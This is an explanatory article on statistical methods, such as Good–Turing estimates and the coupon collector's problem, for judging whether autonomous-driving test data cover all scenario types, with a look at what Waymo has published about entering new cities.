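Researchers have used Good–Turing to estimate the gaps in machine learning data, but seldom for driving. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018) uses examples that appear only once to estimate what training data leave out. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a system has encountered too few times to handle reliably, and this would include ladders for a detector that has encountered only one. It tests the method on sensing devices rather than cars, and notes that few people have connected these statistics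 with the risks of deploying machine learning.

The best-known driving work uses a related puzzle, the coupon collector's problem of working out how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat each type of traffic scenario, such as a lane change, as a sticker. They add an imaginary unseen type with a small probability, say 1 in 1,000. A simulation then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. If the real data contain more scenarios than were needed in 95 per cent of the simulated runs, and no new type has turned up, the team concludes that its list includes every type at least that likely.

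With 15 fairly common types, the answer was 2,991 scenarios. That is almost exactly the number needed to see the imaginary type alone:

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{0.001} \approx 2{,}996$$

A second list, invented to resemble city traffic with many rare types, needed 46,007.

Roßberg's team at a technical university in Ingolstadt, working with Audi, tried the method on drone recordings of German highways (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*). A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories, and the team varied how many categories it could use. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95 per cent confidence.

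| Categories used | New type as common as 1 in 1,000 | New type as common as 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

By the looser standard in the middle column, 9,841 scenarios are more than enough when the network divides them into 64 categories, but less than a third of what is needed when it divides the same scenarios into 253. Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier work, but Hauer's city list already showed the effect. Fine divisions create rare categories, and the rarest one determines how much data the test requires. In the last column, the imaginary type is so rare that it determines the requirement, and the number of categories hardly matters. The figures are approximate because the team ran far fewer simulations than its formula required.

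A more basic problem is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest category it has. Like a closed-set classifier, it has no way to mark a scenario as new, so the absence of new types in its output is no evidence of completeness. Hauer and colleagues notice the same weakness in real driving data that people had sorted by hand into six types. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures only the share of scenario classes in a predefined tree that the test drives have included. A score of 100 per cent means that the drives included every class in the tree, but the tree may not contain every class of scenario.

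The safety standard ISO 21448 contains a rule that avoids sorting altogether. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains, a developer who wants to show that hazardous events are rarer than a rate A must drive a distance of

$$d = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

without a single one, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is too dangerous. For a rate of one event per 100 million miles and an α of 5 per cent, the distance is 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's entire total. If a hazardous event occurs, the developer may have to change the system and start again. The rule needs no list of kinds, but for the same reason it gives engineers no hint of what to add to the taxonomy.

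### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends on what reviewers count as a kind. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. One reviewer might file this under "pedestrian", another under "pedestrian carrying something", and a third might start a new kind. Suppose reviewers used broader kinds, and 90 of the 120 single sightings fell into kinds that already had other members. The estimate would drop from 0.00012 to 0.00003, and the expected rate from 1.2 new kinds a day to about two a week. Sorting sightings by the response the car needs, as Mori and colleagues did with legal duties, makes the estimate more meaningful. The person with the disco ball would then be a new kind only if the ball's reflections or size required the car to drive differently.

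The estimate also covers only what the logger records. If the logger depends on the car's own detector, a chain that the detector never registers will not appear among the unresolved tracks, however often the car passes it. The count of single sightings can therefore fall towards zero even while such objects remain common. Reviewing randomly chosen raw footage is a partial check. If people watch 3,000 random minutes and find nothing that the logger missed, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses something in fewer than one minute in a thousand. For 100 cars each driving 10 hours a day, that still allows up to 60 such minutes daily.

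A new city changes the probabilities. Hauer and colleagues note that many European city centres separate cars from bicycles, while traffic in India is mainly mixed. Koopman lists local customs such as putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces. Seasons also change the probabilities, and a detector trained in summer may have had no heavy parkas in its training data. Engineers can still use the old catalogue, but they have to count the kinds seen only once again in the new city. Suppose the first 50,000 unresolved tracks there include 25 kinds that appear once and are not in the old catalogue. The chance that the next track is a kind new to the company is then 25 / 50,000 = 0.0005, about four times the figure for the old cities.

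Finally, a plastic bag and a person lying in the road count equally, as one kind each. Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency, and compares a severe crash to a lottery jackpot, which a sample of a million tickets will probably not contain. Engineers can weight each single sighting by the harm that a wrong response could cause. If 117 of the 120 have a weight of 1 and three have a weight of 1,000, the total is 3,117, and the three dangerous kinds make up 96 per cent of it. The weighted result is more relevant to safety but much less certain, because one more or one fewer dangerous sighting would change it by about a third.

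### What Waymo has published about entering new cities

Waymo has outlined how it prepares for new cities. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it expands into a new area, releases safety-relevant software or introduces a new vehicle. According to its *Safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025), Waymo compares its driving in each city with a proven baseline, looks for local characteristics and adjusts the software where necessary. For Munich, its *Servus München* (2026) describes manual driving, then detailed mapping, then testing with specialists at the wheel, before a public launch planned for late 2027. Waymo treats winter partly as a separate problem and has tested in the snow of Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas*.

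In its 2025 post on new cities, Waymo also wrote that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". If so, the software generalises well and Koopman's second world is too pessimistic. But Waymo gives no counts, and a falling number of known peculiarities could also mean that Waymo's search is finding only familiar types. The company's 2026 recalls followed its expansion onto freeways, which was a change of road type rather than of city.

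Waymo searches its driving logs with a set of models it calls the Critic. According to Waymo's post about the system, these models pick out interesting or problematic scenes and flag poor driving, which engineers then use to create training examples. The post mainly concerns driverless trips, so it is better evidence of how Waymo learns after a launch than before one. Waymo also says in the post that no amount of manual driving, simulation or work with test drivers can replicate what the car encounters when it is fully in charge. One good reason is that a driverless taxi chooses its own places to pull over. A Waymo car hit a utility pole while pulling over in an alley where a human test driver might never have stopped.

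Waymo also uses a new world model, a program that generates realistic simulated driving, to explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", a spokeswoman told TTNews in February 2026. These simulated scenes can test how the car responds to a rare object, but they can't be included in a Good–Turing estimate because how often they occur depends on the people running the simulator, not on the road.

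To make the estimate themselves, outsiders would need Waymo to publish, for each city, how many unresolved tracks its reviewers sorted, how many kinds appeared once, and the rules for telling kinds apart. None of these posts includes this information.
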